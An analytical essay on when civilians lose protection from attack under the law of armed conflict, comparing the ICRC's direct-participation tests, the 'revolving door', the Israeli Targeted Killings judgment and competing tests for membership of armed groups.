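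Schmitt argues that this is backwards, because soldiers can remove people who are blocking a bridge, but if enough civilians gather at a target, the rule of proportionality could make it completely immune from attack. He cites the 2007 American naval handbook, which allows armies to treat voluntary shields as direct participants, and the 2006 judgment of Israel's High Court, which held that people who act as shields freely and out of support for a terrorist organisation are taking a direct part in hostilities.

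Melzer, who defended the guidance in a 2010 reply, argues that shields can be a legal obstacle only because the law protects them. If they were taking a direct part in hostilities, attackers would not have to count their deaths, and their presence would no longer be an obstacle. Schmitt's position therefore has an odd consequence, since shields would lose their protection for causing a harm that disappears as soon as they lose it. Melzer's argument is more logical, but Schmitt has the better practical point, because a rule that rewards civilians for standing next to targets gives armies a reason to encourage them to do so.

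### Belligerent nexus

An act meets the test of belligerent nexus only if it is designed to do the required harm "in support of a party to the conflict and to the detriment of another". Much wartime violence fails this test because it has nothing to do with defeating the enemy. Bank robbers who take hostages and exchange fire with the police do not meet it, even if people die, because they are not fighting for either side. The same goes for someone who steals army equipment for private use.

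Melzer judges whether an act is designed to hurt one side for the benefit of the other by how an observer could reasonably perceive it in the circumstances at the time, not by the state of mind of the person who commits it. Almost all the experts agreed that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives in a split second. A man who plants a bomb for money is still taking part if the operation is meant to hurt one side for the benefit of the other.

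A narrow exception covers people who do not really act at all. A driver who does not know that someone has hidden a remote-controlled bomb in his van keeps his protection, and so does a civilian whom fighters physically force to give them cover. The operation has a belligerent nexus, but these people are only being used to carry it out. Soldiers who attack the van must count the driver's probable death as harm to a civilian.

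People who defend themselves against unlawful violence do not meet the test either. Suppose soldiers who have left their unit break into a house to rob and kill the family, and the family shoots back. If shooting back counted as direct participation, resisting would make the family lawful targets and the illegal attack legal. Melzer calls this result absurd, though he limits the exception to necessary and proportionate force.

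Riots and political demonstrations usually lack belligerent nexus as well, even when they are violent and weaken a government at war, because their main purpose is to express dissatisfaction with the authorities. Police who suppress a riot are exercising authority over a population rather than fighting the enemy. Violence between civilians is harder to classify, but it is most likely to meet the test if it stems from the same political or ethnic hatred as the war and also does military harm. Melzer admits that the test can be difficult to apply, particularly where gangsters or pirates operate during a conflict.

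Schmitt finds this the least controversial of the three tests, but would accept an act that supports one party "or" harms another, rather than requiring both. Early in the Iraq war, for example, Shia militias opposed both sides and hoped to fill the gap that the government's defeat would leave. Melzer considers violence that supports neither party a matter for law enforcement, unless it becomes serious enough to be a separate armed conflict.

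### Five cases

The table shows how the three tests apply to the two ammunition drivers, the lookout, the bomb-maker and a crowd of refugees blocking a road an army needs.

| Case | Threshold of harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Does the civilian lose protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driver takes ammunition to an active firing position at the front | Met, since the guns are about to use it against the enemy | Met, as an integral part of the fighting | Met, since the delivery supports one army against the other | Yes |
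| A driver takes ammunition from a factory to a port | Met at most in the long run | Not met, since the journey is too remote from any specific operation | No need to decide | No |
| One of several lookouts watches the road during an ambush | Met, since the ambush is likely to kill or wound soldiers | Met, even if the ambush could succeed without him | Met, if the ambush supports a party to the conflict | Yes |
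| A civilian assembles improvised bombs in a workshop | Met, since the bombs are likely to kill soldiers | Disputed: Melzer generally says no, and Schmitt says yes if their use is near and almost certain | Met, if the bombs are for use on behalf of a party | Disputed |
| Fleeing refugees block a road and delay an army | Met, since the delay hinders a military operation | Met, since the crowd itself blocks the road | Not met, since the refugees are only trying to escape | No |

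If the refugees had blocked the road to delay government troops while insurgents withdrew, their act would have had a belligerent nexus, even if the crowd and the delay were the same. The lookout's position also depends on the purpose of the ambush. If he is helping a gang rob an army lorry and sell its contents, he has committed a crime but has not taken part in the war.

### The American approach

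The United States has ratified neither Additional Protocol. Krebsbach (2017), a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, explains in *Totality of the Circumstances* that the American government supports the principle behind the protocols' wording on direct participation but does not regard the exact wording as customary law. The paper compares the ICRC's guidance with the Department of Defense's 2015 law of war manual.

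Under the American manual, civilians can take a direct part in hostilities without joining in combat if they "effectively and substantially" contribute to an enemy's ability to "conduct or sustain combat operations". The size of the contribution is therefore itself a reason to count it. Melzer, by contrast, leaves out civilians who finance an army or make its weapons, however vital their contribution, because the harm is more than one step away.

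The standard would make little difference to the lookout or the driver at the front, who lose protection under either approach. It would make it easier to justify attacking the bomb-maker, whose work contributes substantially to an insurgent group's ability to fight. More troublingly, a literal reading might also remove protection from the driver on the way to the port and the workers who loaded his lorry, because an army cannot sustain combat without ammunition. Krebsbach recognises this problem and asks what "sustain" means here and how broadly it could be interpreted.

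He still prefers a broad standard. He thinks the ICRC gives too much weight to humanitarian concerns and too little to military necessity, so that people who support an armed group can use the law to protect themselves while doing work that would make a soldier a target. Schmitt's objections are milder. He criticises the guidance for leaving too much out, but considers the three tests its most satisfactory part and better than the old lists of examples, because they at least give soldiers criteria for judging an act.

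The 2007 naval handbook requires each case to be judged on its facts, which lets a commander respond to circumstances that no rule foresaw. This approach is less useful to civilians who want to know beforehand what to avoid. A lorry driver can understand that he should not take shells to the front, but he cannot easily tell whether his work contributes "substantially" to sustaining combat, and he may never learn how the other side has judged it.

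### Civilian hackers

The three tests apply in the same way to a civilian using a computer as to one using a rifle. At the ICRC's meetings, the experts clearly regarded computer network attacks that do military harm in an armed conflict as part of the hostilities. Such an attack can cause devastating malfunctions even if it does no physical damage.

Suppose a volunteer disables the network that an army uses to direct its air defences. This harms the army's military operations. The harm is also direct, since Melzer treats network attacks like mines and remote-controlled missiles, for which the attacker's distance makes no difference. If she did it to help the other side, the act has a belligerent nexus and she loses her protection while it lasts. The army could then lawfully attack her at her desk, subject to the other rules on attacks, including proportionality towards her family and neighbours.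 The same applies if the army's engineers block her attempt, because likely harm is enough.

Much of what civilian hackers might do in a war falls short of the threshold of harm required to lose protection from attack. Melzer lists the manipulation of computer networks among the acts that do not reach this threshold unless they have adverse military effects. A hacker who defaces a ministry's website or shuts down an online bank may cause alarm and expense, but remains protected. Taking a railway's computers offline would meet the threshold if the army was moving troops by rail. Attacks on hospitals and water systems are harder to classify. On Melzer's account, interrupting a civilian water supply is not enough by itself, but switching off the equipment that keeps patients alive is likely to kill people, and so meets the threshold even without military harm.

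Breaking into a network to steal information can also reach the threshold, but direct causation depends on what the information is for. Stealing plans and passing them straight to troops preparing an attack is an integral part of that attack. Stealing a general collection of emails that analysts might find useful later is closer to the strategic intelligence work that most of the experts excluded.

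Someone who writes malicious software resembles the bomb-maker. On Melzer's reasoning, a programmer who builds a tool for one planned attack on an army's network takes part in that attack, while one who publishes a tool for any sympathiser to use is only building capacity. Schmitt's approach would also cover a programmer who knows that others will almost certainly use the tool against the army within days.

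Some attacks need many participants, as when thousands of people send requests to the same server until it stops responding. If they are acting together in a concrete operation against a military server, each arguably plays an integral part in it, just as one lookout among several does even though he is not indispensable. The comparison is strained, because a lookout has a distinct job, while one person in ten thousand adds almost nothing. But Melzer sets no minimum amount of harm, so nothing in the tests clearly excludes such a person. The tests would then suggest that an army may kill a teenager for sending a small amount of traffic, which is a reason to doubt either the comparison or the tests. The case is easier for the owner of a computer that hackers have secretly taken over, who keeps his protection because, like the driver with a hidden bomb in his van, he does not know what part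 he is playing.

Belligerent nexus depends on the purpose of the act much more than on the person's motive. If a criminal breaks into an army's computers and demands a ransom for his own profit, his act lacks this nexus, just as stealing army equipment does. If a hacker attacked both armies because she hated the war, her act would also lack it under Melzer's wording, but not under Schmitt's.

### Reporting troops by phone

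Suppose an army runs an app through which civilians send it photographs and locations of enemy vehicles. A civilian can do more harm with one such report than many people do with a rifle. The guidance does not discuss apps like this, but the experts considered a similar case, in which a woman repeatedly looked into a building where soldiers had taken cover and indicated their position to the forces attacking them. The experts thought that whether she lost protection from attack depended on how important her information was to directly causing the harm, and therefore to carrying out a specific operation.

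On that reasoning, a civilian who uses the app to send a tank's position to a waiting artillery crew is taking a direct part in hostilities, because the message is an integral part of the strike even though someone else fires the gun. Melzer compares the threshold of harm here to that for sabotage, since sending tactical targeting information for an attack is one of his examples.

The app makes it difficult to say when a report belongs to a concrete operation. One message may lead to a strike within minutes. Another may sit in a database with thousands of others until an analyst notices a pattern, and most may never lead to anything. The sender does the same thing each time, without knowing how the report will be used. The Yugoslav tribunal's distinction suggests that senders keep their protection if their reports are not for immediate use. Israel's High Court took a broader view in 2006,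 when it counted anyone who collects intelligence on the army as a direct participant, even if the intelligence does not concern the hostilities. App users could therefore lose protection under the Israeli approach that they would keep under the tribunal's.

The purpose of a message can also affect whether the sender loses protection. A woman who warns her neighbours that tanks are coming, so that they can take shelter, is not trying to help one army defeat another, even if soldiers read her warning. The same is true of a boy who posts a video of a convoy because he finds it exciting. But if he sends the video through the army's app, he almost certainly knows what the app is for, so his excitement no longer matters.

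A soldier who sees someone in the distance holding up a phone cannot tell whether that person is directing artillery, filming for friends or looking for a signal. Where such doubt remains, Melzer presumes that the civilian is protected, whereas Schmitt would treat unclear cases as direct participation, partly to encourage civilians to stay away from the fighting.

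## How long does a civilian who has taken part stay open to attack?

A civilian who sends an artillery crew the position of a tank may spend two minutes on the message and the rest of the day at work. Under article 51(3), she loses her protection only "for such time" as she takes a direct part in hostilities. Someone therefore has to decide when her participation begins and ends, and whether it continues between messages if she sends one every week.

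The problem is older than the treaty. In 1863, during the American Civil War, Francis Lieber wrote a code of war for the Union army. Under the code, commanders could deal summarily with men who fought outside any organised army, made "intermitting returns to their homes" and passed for peaceful citizens in between, treating them as highway robbers or pirates. In *And for Such Time As*, Boothby (2010), a Royal Air Force lawyer, takes this as an early opinion that such men lost their protection continuously. He thinks the ICRC's guidance makes the period of lost protection much too short.

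### When a hostile act begins and ends

Melzer says a civilian is open to attack during the hostile act itself, such as firing a rifle or burying a bomb. He also includes preparation, the journey out and the journey back, as long as each is an integral part of that specific act.

A civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for a raid takes a direct part in hostilities while loading them, even if the aircraft will not leave until the next day and the crew will choose the target in flight. Equipping or transporting fighters and positioning weapons also count if they are done for a specific hostile act. Buying, smuggling and hiding weapons generally do not, because they only build capacity to fight.

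The journey out begins when the person sets off to carry out a specific operation. The journey back ends when he has physically separated himself from the operation, for example by hiding his weapon and turning to something else. Until then he is withdrawing rather than surrendering, so the enemy may still attack him. Most of the ICRC's experts thought the journey out should count as taking part, but they were more hesitant about the return. Some feared that leaving people open to attack after the act would invite arbitrary and unnecessary killing.

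A computer attack requires no travel, so the period is shorter. Suppose a volunteer spends an hour preparing to break into a particular air-defence network and ten minutes doing it. On Melzer's account, she is open to attack for seventy minutes, even if the network stays down for a week. An army will seldom identify and find her that quickly, so dealing with her will often fall to the police.

Boothby objects to the requirement that preparation be "integral" to a specific act. He prefers a phrase from the ICRC's own 1987 commentary on Protocol I, "any action carried out with a view to combat". The difference matters for a man outside any armed group who fights regularly, and who cleans and hides his rifle after each engagement. Melzer thinks hiding the rifle helps to end the man's participation, while Boothby thinks it starts the next act, so that the man goes on participating for as long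 as he keeps the rifle hidden and ready.

This test is hard to reconcile with what Boothby writes about bombs. He agrees with Melzer that someone who assembles bombs for unspecified future attacks is only creating a capacity. But the hidden rifle is also for an unspecified future fight. A man with ten home-made bombs in his shed could therefore keep his protection while his neighbour lost it for hiding one rifle. The difference may be that the neighbour has fought before and means to use the weapon himself, but then he would lose protection more because of his history than because he hid the rifle.

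Boothby is more convincing about the journey home. If the journey to an attack counts from the moment a person sets off, it seems arbitrary to stop counting the return before he arrives. Counting the whole return would add an hour or two to the time he can be attacked in most cases. The dispute over whether he can be attacked between attacks involves much longer periods.

### The revolving door

Suppose a man plants a bomb beside a military road on days 1, 8, 15 and 22 of a 28-day month. He sets out at the same hour each time, and each attack takes six hours, including travel. Between attacks he lives at home and does nothing hostile.

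If he acts alone, Melzer's rule leaves him open to attack for 24 of the month's 672 hours, or 3.6%. He loses and regains his protection four times. Lawyers call this pattern the "revolving door", and many mean it as a criticism. Schmitt, for example, warned that if civilians could repeatedly opt in and out of the fighting, the soldiers they attacked would soon lose respect for the law, which would endanger other civilians.

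Melzer calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. It prevents attacks on civilians who pose no military threat at the time. Soldiers can arrest the bomber on day 10, for example, but may not bomb his house to kill him.

A civilian who has taken part stays open to attack only while he remains a threat, because the law removes protection to prevent harm, not to punish it. If the purpose were punishment, the length of time would depend on what he had done. Someone whose bomb killed ten soldiers would stay open to attack for longer than someone whose bomb failed to explode, and neither would regain protection by giving up bombs.

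His earlier bombs can then justify an attack on day 10 only as evidence of what he will do next. Melzer considers this evidence too weak. He argues that what a civilian does in a war depends on constantly changing circumstances, and that even repeated participation, whether willing or under pressure, does not reliably predict future conduct.

That seems too strong for this man. After three bombs exactly a week apart, most people would expect a fourth. Melzer's argument works better as a reason for a general rule, because soldiers would have to make such predictions about many people, usually with much poorer information. Some of those people will have helped once or twice because an armed group threatened them, and may never do so again.

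Melzer admits that the revolving door makes it harder for armed forces to respond effectively. He thinks they must accept this to protect the population from mistaken or arbitrary attacks, as long as civilians take part only on a "spontaneous, unorganized or sporadic basis".

### The Targeted Killings judgment

Israel's High Court (Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch) gave a different answer in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* in December 2006, more than two years before the ICRC published its guidance. Two human rights groups had asked the court to stop the government from killing selected members of Palestinian armed organisations. According to the groups, the policy had killed almost 300 of these members by the end of 2005, along with about 150 civilians near them.

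The organisations argued that a civilian regains protection the moment he returns home, even if he intends to fight again. Antonio Cassese, a former president of the Yugoslav tribunal, supported a similarly narrow reading in an expert opinion, giving shooting and laying a mine as examples of when a civilian loses protection. The government replied that customary law, which binds Israel even though it has not joined Protocol I, sets no time limit on the loss of protection. It also asked the court to recognise a third category, "unlawful combatants", who could be attacked like soldiers but would have none of a soldier's rights.

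The court accepted neither position. It held that the words "for such time" are part of customary law and that it had too little evidence to recognise a third category. Members of the armed organisations were therefore civilians, whom the army could attack only while they took a direct part in hostilities. But the court interpreted that period broadly for some of them.

In paragraph 39 of the judgment, Barak describes two extremes. A civilian who takes part once or sporadically and then breaks off regains his protection, and the army may not attack him for his past acts. A civilian who makes a terrorist organisation his "home", and who carries out a chain of hostile acts in his role there, stays open to attack throughout the chain, including during short rests, which Barak considers "nothing more than preparation for the next hostile act".

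Under this reading, the bomber, if he has such a role, stays open to attack from the start of his first attack to the end of his last. That is 510 hours, or 76% of the month, and he spends 486 of them at home. It is uncertain whether the court would count his case as a chain. Each of his rests lasts 162 hours, nearly a week, and the court did not say how long a "short" rest can be. It left the large area between the extremes to be decided case by case.

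Paragraph 40 attaches four conditions to any such attack:

- The army must have reliable, verified information about who the person is and what he is doing. The burden of proof is heavy, and in cases of doubt the army must check carefully before it attacks.
- It must use less harmful means, such as arrest, where it can. An arrest is ruled out if it would do more harm to civilians nearby.
- After the attack, an independent investigation must establish whether the army identified the right person and what the circumstances were. In appropriate cases the state should consider compensating innocent civilians it has harmed.
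- Harm to bystanders must be proportionate. Soldiers may shoot at a sniper who is firing from his porch even if they might hit a passer-by, but they may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents.

These conditions matter more between attacks than during them. Soldiers who see a man burying a bomb can tell what he is doing, but when he is eating dinner they depend entirely on intelligence, and his family may be with him. The independent investigation is an unusual safeguard, but because it takes place after the attack, it can protect only people the army suspects later.

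Eichensehr (2007) argued in *On Target?* that the conditions were not enough. She pointed out that the court set no maximum length for a chain or for the rests within it, so the army might attack someone during a rest of days or even weeks. The traditional reading usually allowed the army to target a civilian only in the hours around that civilian's own attack.

She mainly objects that the court treated "for such time" as a question of timing and overlooked its value as evidence. If soldiers may attack a civilian only while he is preparing an attack, carrying it out or returning from it, the timing indicates that he is an immediate threat. She argued that under the court's reading, the army need only show that someone is still an active member of an organisation, and the threat is then presumed. Strikes on people at rest are also more likely to kill the civilians around them.

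The judgment is somewhat stricter than this suggests, since it requires a chain of hostile acts as well as a place in the organisation. But it also treats planning attacks and sending others to carry them out as direct participation, which makes a chain easier to establish. Eichensehr herself accepted that the law should cover leaders who never carry weapons. She suggested allowing attacks on them when they meet associates, discuss plans or give orders, though she conceded that intelligence might never be precise enough for this. She also suggested a stricter proportionality rule for attacks on a leader who posed no imminent threat. If an army could normally justify ten civilian deaths to kill him, it might then be allowed only five, or two.

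### The man who acts alone

The court and the ICRC disagree less about members of armed groups than their reasoning suggests. The court calls these members civilians but extends the time during which they count as taking part. Melzer, writing for the ICRC, says that members with a lasting combat role are no longer civilians, so the time limit does not apply to them. Under both approaches, the army may attack a group's regular bomb-planter at home.

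The case of a man who plants the same bombs on the same days but belongs to no group is more open to dispute. In Melzer's view, he regains his protection after each bomb. The court's example of a chain of hostile acts involves someone with a role in an organisation, so this man probably falls in the court's grey area.

Boothby objects that an army cook is open to attack at all times, while a civilian who attacks that army every week is protected for most of the week. He thinks this gives regular attackers a privilege that soldiers lack and upsets the law's equal treatment of the two sides. He also questions Melzer's contrast between predictable members of armed groups and unpredictable civilians, since some members change jobs and some civilians attack regularly for months.

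Boothby would restore protection after isolated or sporadic acts but not between repeated ones. A persistent participant would stay open to attack until he clearly disengaged or had gone long enough without taking part. Boothby reports that the United States also rejects the "revolving door" of protection between repeated acts, and considers repeated participation when deciding whether someone is continuously engaged. His source is private correspondence in 2009 with Parks, a leading critic of the guidance, so it is weaker evidence than a published government statement.

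Both sides rely on the same sentence in the 1987 commentary, which says a civilian has no protection "for as long as his participation lasts". Boothby takes this to describe a continuous period, which could include the gaps between attacks. Melzer applies it to each act and cites the next sentence, which says the civilian may not be attacked afterwards because he "no longer presents any danger".

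Boothby bases the rule on the person's decision to join in the fighting rather than on danger, because a civilian who refuels a bomber takes part without being violent himself. This makes it easier to explain why a civilian stays open to attack between the attacks he takes part in, but it also brings the rule closer to punishment, because a past decision cannot be undone even once the danger has passed. A rule based on decisions also fits badly with civilians whom an armed group has forced to take part.

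Melzer had already answered part of this objection in the guidance. He accepts the argument about equality for armed groups, because fighters who regained protection between operations would have a significant advantage over soldiers and a reason to live as farmers by day and fighters by night. But he thinks the treaty wording rules out the same treatment for individuals, because direct participation refers to specific acts. The prevailing view among the ICRC's experts was that only membership of armed forces or an organised armed group, and not a civilian's repeated acts, could remove protection continuously.

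Boothby is right that this distinction makes little sense if only the threat matters, since a weekly bomb is as dangerous from a man acting alone as from a member of a group. Melzer's position is stronger on the risk of mistakes. An army can check a member's role as well as his past attacks, for example by finding out whom he reports to and whether he still does so, but it may have only the past attacks to go on when a man acts alone. Some experts also observed that soldiers responding to an attack usually know too little about their attackers to act on anything except what they are doing at that moment. Boothby's rule would therefore matter mainly in planned operations, where an army has time to build a file on someone and perhaps to arrange an arrest.

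### What each answer gives up

The table applies each answer to the bomber's 28 days, on the assumption that the facts bring him within it.

| What leaves him open to attack | Hours out of 672 | What the answer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Each specific act (Melzer, for a civilian outside any group) | 24 (3.6%) | An army cannot attack a repeat attacker between bombs, even if it expects another |
| A chain of acts within an organisation (Barak and colleagues) | 510 (76%) | Someone who decides to stop may still be attacked while he appears to be resting |
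| Persistent participation (Boothby) | At least 510 | The same, and he must also disengage clearly or wait an unspecified time |
| Membership by combat role (Melzer, for a group's fighters) | All 672 if he keeps the role all month | Someone who has stopped planting bombs remains a target until he leaves the group or takes up a lasting non-combat role |

The figure of 510 hours depends on hindsight. After the first bomb, nobody watching the man could know there would be a second, and on the court's account someone who takes part once and then breaks off is protected. If an army had to wait for the second bomb before treating him as a repeat attacker, he would be open to attack for 348 hours, or 52% of the month. The end of the chain is just as hard to identify, because the hours after the last bomb look like another rest.

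Suppose two men have each planted bombs on days 1, 8 and 15. One has decided to stop, and the other is planning his next attack for day 22. On day 18 both are at home, and the army has the same information about each. If the army is allowed to attack between bombings, it could kill the man who has given up fighting. If it has to wait for the next act, the other man may plant his next bomb before anyone finds him. Arresting both men would avoid both outcomes, but it is possible only where soldiers or police can reach them.

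## Who counts as a member of a group that has no uniforms?

An army may attack a man who regularly plants bombs for a rebel group while he is at home, but on Melzer's account it may not do the same to a man who plants identical bombs independently. A person's life can therefore depend on whether he belongs to the group. An enlistment record usually shows whether someone is a soldier, but most rebel groups keep no such records, and people have many kinds of ties to them, including kinship, fear and sympathy.

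Critics have disagreed about whether Melzer's test of membership, the continuous combat function, is too narrow, and about how an army could know that a particular person meets it.

### Continuous combat function

Melzer distinguishes a rebel movement from its army. A movement may have political and humanitarian wings as well as a fighting force, but only the fighting force is the "organised armed group" whose members the enemy may attack at any time. Someone can therefore belong to the movement, and say so in public, without being a member of the armed group.

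For Melzer, membership in an armed group depends on what a person does for it. Someone whose continuing role includes preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts is a member. People become involved with armed groups by choice, under compulsion, or through a clan or family, but Melzer does not treat any of these as enough for membership, because he thinks such tests invite error and abuse.

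Repeated conduct can become a kind of status. Once a man's job in the group is planting bombs, the army can attack him without showing that he is doing anything hostile at the time. He stops being a member, even without announcing it, if he moves away for good and returns to civilian life, or if he permanently takes up political or administrative work.

Planners and commanders are members even if they never handle a weapon. So is a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight, even before his first attack. Gaggioli, in *Targeting Individuals Belonging to an Armed Group*, gives the extreme case of someone trained for a single suicide attack. She considers him a member before the attack because "continuous" describes his place in the group, not how often he fights. The test can therefore cover people who have not yet committed a hostile act, which a purely conduct-based criterion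 could not.

On Melzer's account, recruiters, trainers, financiers and propagandists remain civilians even if they work for the group for years. So do people who buy, smuggle, make or maintain its weapons outside specific operations, and people who collect non-tactical intelligence. They become members only if they also have a combat role, as a financier would if he helped plan attacks. These exclusions follow from Melzer's tests for direct participation, so anyone who rejects his view of the bomb-maker will also disagree with him about who is a member.

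Like reservists, former fighters who have gone home are civilians unless the group calls them back. When part of a state's army rebels, Melzer uses its existing ranks and units to determine who belongs, for as long as the rebels keep that structure. He also applies the functional test to people who fight for a state without enlisting. If a government gives a private contractor a continuous combat role, the contractor becomes a member of its armed forces and is no longer a civilian.

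Gaggioli prefers to determine membership by a person's function in the group, though she finds this test hard to apply. If membership depended entirely on conduct, she argues, it would add nothing to the rule on direct participation in hostilities. If it depended on whom the group regards as a member, the enemy would rarely have access to the evidence, and groups have reasons to exaggerate their numbers. The Islamic State, for example, has claimed attacks after the event.

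### The army cook and the rebel cook

Kenneth Watkin, a Canadian military lawyer, objected that the guidance treats the two sides unequally because it leaves an army's cook open to attack but protects a rebel group's cook. Schmitt similarly called the result an "inequity in the law", according to *Targeting Members of Non-State Armed Groups in NIACs*, a chapter on non-international armed conflicts. The objection is awkward for Melzer because he had himself relied on equality when he denied rebel fighters the protection that civilians regain each time they stop taking part in the fighting.

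Melzer replied that army cooks also have a combat function, because they are "trained, armed, and expected" to fight if they meet the enemy. Ohlin's *Targeting Co-Belligerents* (2011) quotes this reply alongside another, that soldiers are targets because of their formal status, not their functions.

The two replies are hard to reconcile. The army cook's training is irrelevant if formal status decides membership, but if training and expectation decide it, a rebel cook whom the group has armed and prepared to fight must also be a member. The reply about training is stronger because it treats the two cooks alike when their positions are alike. It would protect only a rebel cook who does nothing but cook, and his closest counterpart on the other side is a caterer under contract to the army.

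An American court case shows how hard it can be to find a cook with no combat role. Al-Bihani, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, claimed he had only cooked for his brigade. The trial judge found that he had also carried a rifle and ammunition and taken orders from an al-Qaeda commander. The appeal court noted that he had gone with the brigade onto the battlefield and retreated and surrendered on its orders. The courts were deciding whether the government could detain him, not whether soldiers could have attacked him, but on these facts he would probably have had trouble showing that he had no combat role.

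Gaggioli finds the ICRC's position reasonable because there is little or no military need to kill cooks. But that is also a reason to spare army cooks, much as Blum proposed. As Ohlin points out, the law could restore equality by exposing every member of both forces to attack, or only those with a combat function. Watkin's objection therefore shows that the two sides' rules differ, but not which should change.

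For some groups the answer may make little difference. The Obama administration argued in the Guantánamo cases that al-Qaeda existed only to carry out attacks, so all its members were working towards them in some way. Ohlin thinks every member of such a group may have a combat function. This argument would not work for Hamas, the Palestinian movement that has governed Gaza, or the Taliban, because both also performed civilian functions.

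### The American list of signs

The US Department of Defense defines membership more broadly. *A Living Document* (Maddocks, 2024) explains that under the department's law of war manual, American forces may attack members of a hostile armed group at any time. Members can include people whose tasks resemble "combat, combat support, or combat service support" in a state's army. Combat service support covers work such as supply, so a rebel group's cooks could count as members, along with its bomb-makers and weapons smugglers.

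Maddocks, a former British army lawyer who teaches at the US military academy, thinks this approach is broadly reasonable. In her view the ICRC's test is clear but leaves out people whose work is integral to a group's ability to fight, such as a full-time maker of roadside bombs.

She is more critical of the signs by which American forces are supposed to recognise a member. Some are formal, such as holding a rank or carrying a document that identifies the person as a member. Others are kinds of behaviour:

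- following the group's directions
- travelling along certain clandestine routes
- entering safe houses that outsiders may not use
- going with members to remote places, or accompanying them during operations

The manual also allows American forces to treat people who are not formal members as "constructively part of the group" if they take a sufficient part in its activities or substantially support its operations.

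Maddocks argues that these criteria could catch people with only weak links to the fighting. Residents of territory governed by an armed group may have little choice but to use its guesthouses or routes. Some groups also run public services through a separate political or social wing, and the manual includes no warning that such a wing's staff remain civilians. Someone who accompanies the group and provides food might count as a member, although a contractor who does the same for an army is a civilian. Trying to correct the inequality that Watkin complained of could therefore create the opposite inequality.

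Several of the signs come from American court cases about detention at Guantánamo Bay. In one case, a court considered a stay in an al-Qaeda guesthouse "overwhelming" evidence that a man was part of the organisation. Maddocks questions whether such cases can show whom soldiers may kill. A government can often detain someone merely because he is a security threat, and American courts tend to defer to the executive on matters of war. The cases also concern one organisation, and a stay in another group's guesthouse may mean much less.

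She also objects to the manual's explanation that members can be attacked because they "share in their group's hostile intent". In rules of engagement, hostile intent usually means a threat that someone poses at the time, so the phrase blurs the difference between conduct and status. It is also inaccurate for people the group forced to join, including children, who may have a combat role without sharing its aims.

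Leaving the group is difficult under the manual too. A former member must have "unambiguously ceased" to belong and must show this clearly to the opposing forces. He might formally renounce the group, or join a reconciliation programme and swear loyalty to the government. The passage of time counts only alongside other signs that he has left. Maddocks thinks a former commander could reasonably be expected to renounce the group in public, but not someone who still lives under its control. The bomber who quietly decides to stop on day 18 might have no safe way to tell the army. She warns that without such a signal, the army could attack someone based on outdated intelligence.

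Ohlin suggests a more workable rule for deciding when someone has left a group. He considers requiring a public repudiation, as some American courts do for people who withdraw from a criminal conspiracy. But he would also accept that someone has left if he has gone a sustained period without doing what made him a member, such as taking and carrying out orders. An army would still have to find out that the orders had stopped, which may be harder than finding out that they had been given.

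### Five ways to link a person to a group

Ohlin arrived at functional membership by asking what entitles a government to kill a suspected terrorist who is not attacking anyone. He argues that one person acting alone hardly ever threatens a whole state, so the government has to connect the suspect to an organisation that does. He compared five kinds of "linking principle" that might make this connection. His comparison analyses legal concepts and does not measure how often each kind would lead to a mistaken killing.

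Direct participation links a person to the fighting through a hostile act. Ohlin finds it hard to apply because lawyers disagree about how close the act must be to the harm. Co-belligerency comes from the law of neutrality, which lets a state at war treat another state as an enemy if the other refuses to stay neutral. States choose publicly whether to stay neutral, but individuals have no comparable way to declare neutrality. In Al-Bihani's case, the appeal court thought applying co-belligerency to an irregular force would be like treating a local lodge of Freemasons as a sovereign state.

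A third possible test is whether the organisation controls what the person does. This would exclude many of the people the United States was targeting, because their local groups shared al-Qaeda's ideology but did not take its orders. The fourth test is membership. The last comes from criminal law and covers complicity (contributing to a crime) and conspiracy (agreeing with others to commit one).

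Ohlin concludes that criminal-law principles protect liberty less than membership does when they are applied outside a courtroom, even though they judge a person by what he has done rather than what he is. Complicity covers a great many people, including some whose contribution to a crime was quite indirect. That breadth is tolerable in a trial because the accused can challenge the evidence before a neutral judge. A person whom a drone is about to attack has no such chance, so a government that uses complicity to choose its targets applies the same broad definition without the safeguards of a trial.

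Ohlin prefers membership because it is more public. A soldier in uniform knows he is a target, and so does everyone else. Terrorists do not wear uniforms, so Ohlin turns to functional membership, under which a person counts as a member if he has been taking orders from the group's hierarchy and carrying them out over time. He calls this a hybrid of status and conduct. Even a soldier's status depends partly on conduct, since he shows it by wearing a uniform and carrying arms openly.

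Ohlin's conclusion counts against broad conduct-based criteria such as complicity, but it is weaker against conduct-based criteria in general than it seems. Melzer's rule for civilians is also based on conduct, but it is narrow and exposes people to attack for less time than membership would. Ohlin rejects a rule that depends on what someone is doing at each moment because outsiders would find it hard to monitor. That is a fair point about enforcement, but it does not show that such a rule would allow more people to be killed.

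The argument from publicity is also weaker for functional membership, which Ohlin admits is "far less public and transparent" than formal membership. A man who takes orders in secret has not declared his membership, so an army must identify him through informers, intercepted messages or patterns in his behaviour. Ohlin's argument holds up best on procedure, where he warns that a broad test that works in a court can be dangerous where the suspect cannot answer.

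### What counts as evidence of membership?

An army has to establish that an armed group exists before asking whether someone belongs to it. Some rebel forces, such as the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, had uniforms and a structure like that of a state's army. Al-Qaeda is closer to a network, and its leaders may not know exactly who belongs to it. Gaggioli has little doubt that the Islamic State was an organised armed group in Iraq and Syria, but she finds insufficient evidence that either it or al-Qaeda forms a single armed group worldwide. A shared ideology and loose contacts between cells are not enough to make them one group.

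Gaggioli finds little help in the ICRC's guidance even for a well-organised group. The guidance has one paragraph on how to recognise a combat function in practice, and the signs it lists are uniforms, distinctive emblems, certain weapons and repeated hostile acts. Gaggioli points out that none of these shows a person's function. People wear a uniform whatever their job, and repeated hostile acts are evidence of conduct rather than function.

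Some people have both a political and a military role. Gaggioli suggests looking at which one predominates, though she concedes that the facts may not make this clear. For people who switch between roles, she would look at the role they have at the moment of the attack. An army would then need current information about a person's role, which may have changed recently.

She sets a stricter standard of evidence than the American manual does. She would require that the group gave the person a mission beforehand and that he took it on, freely or under coercion. Relevant evidence includes the group training him to fight, supplying him with weapons, choosing his targets or helping him plan an attack. A pledge of allegiance is not enough by itself, and neither is a single attack, which she would treat as direct participation.

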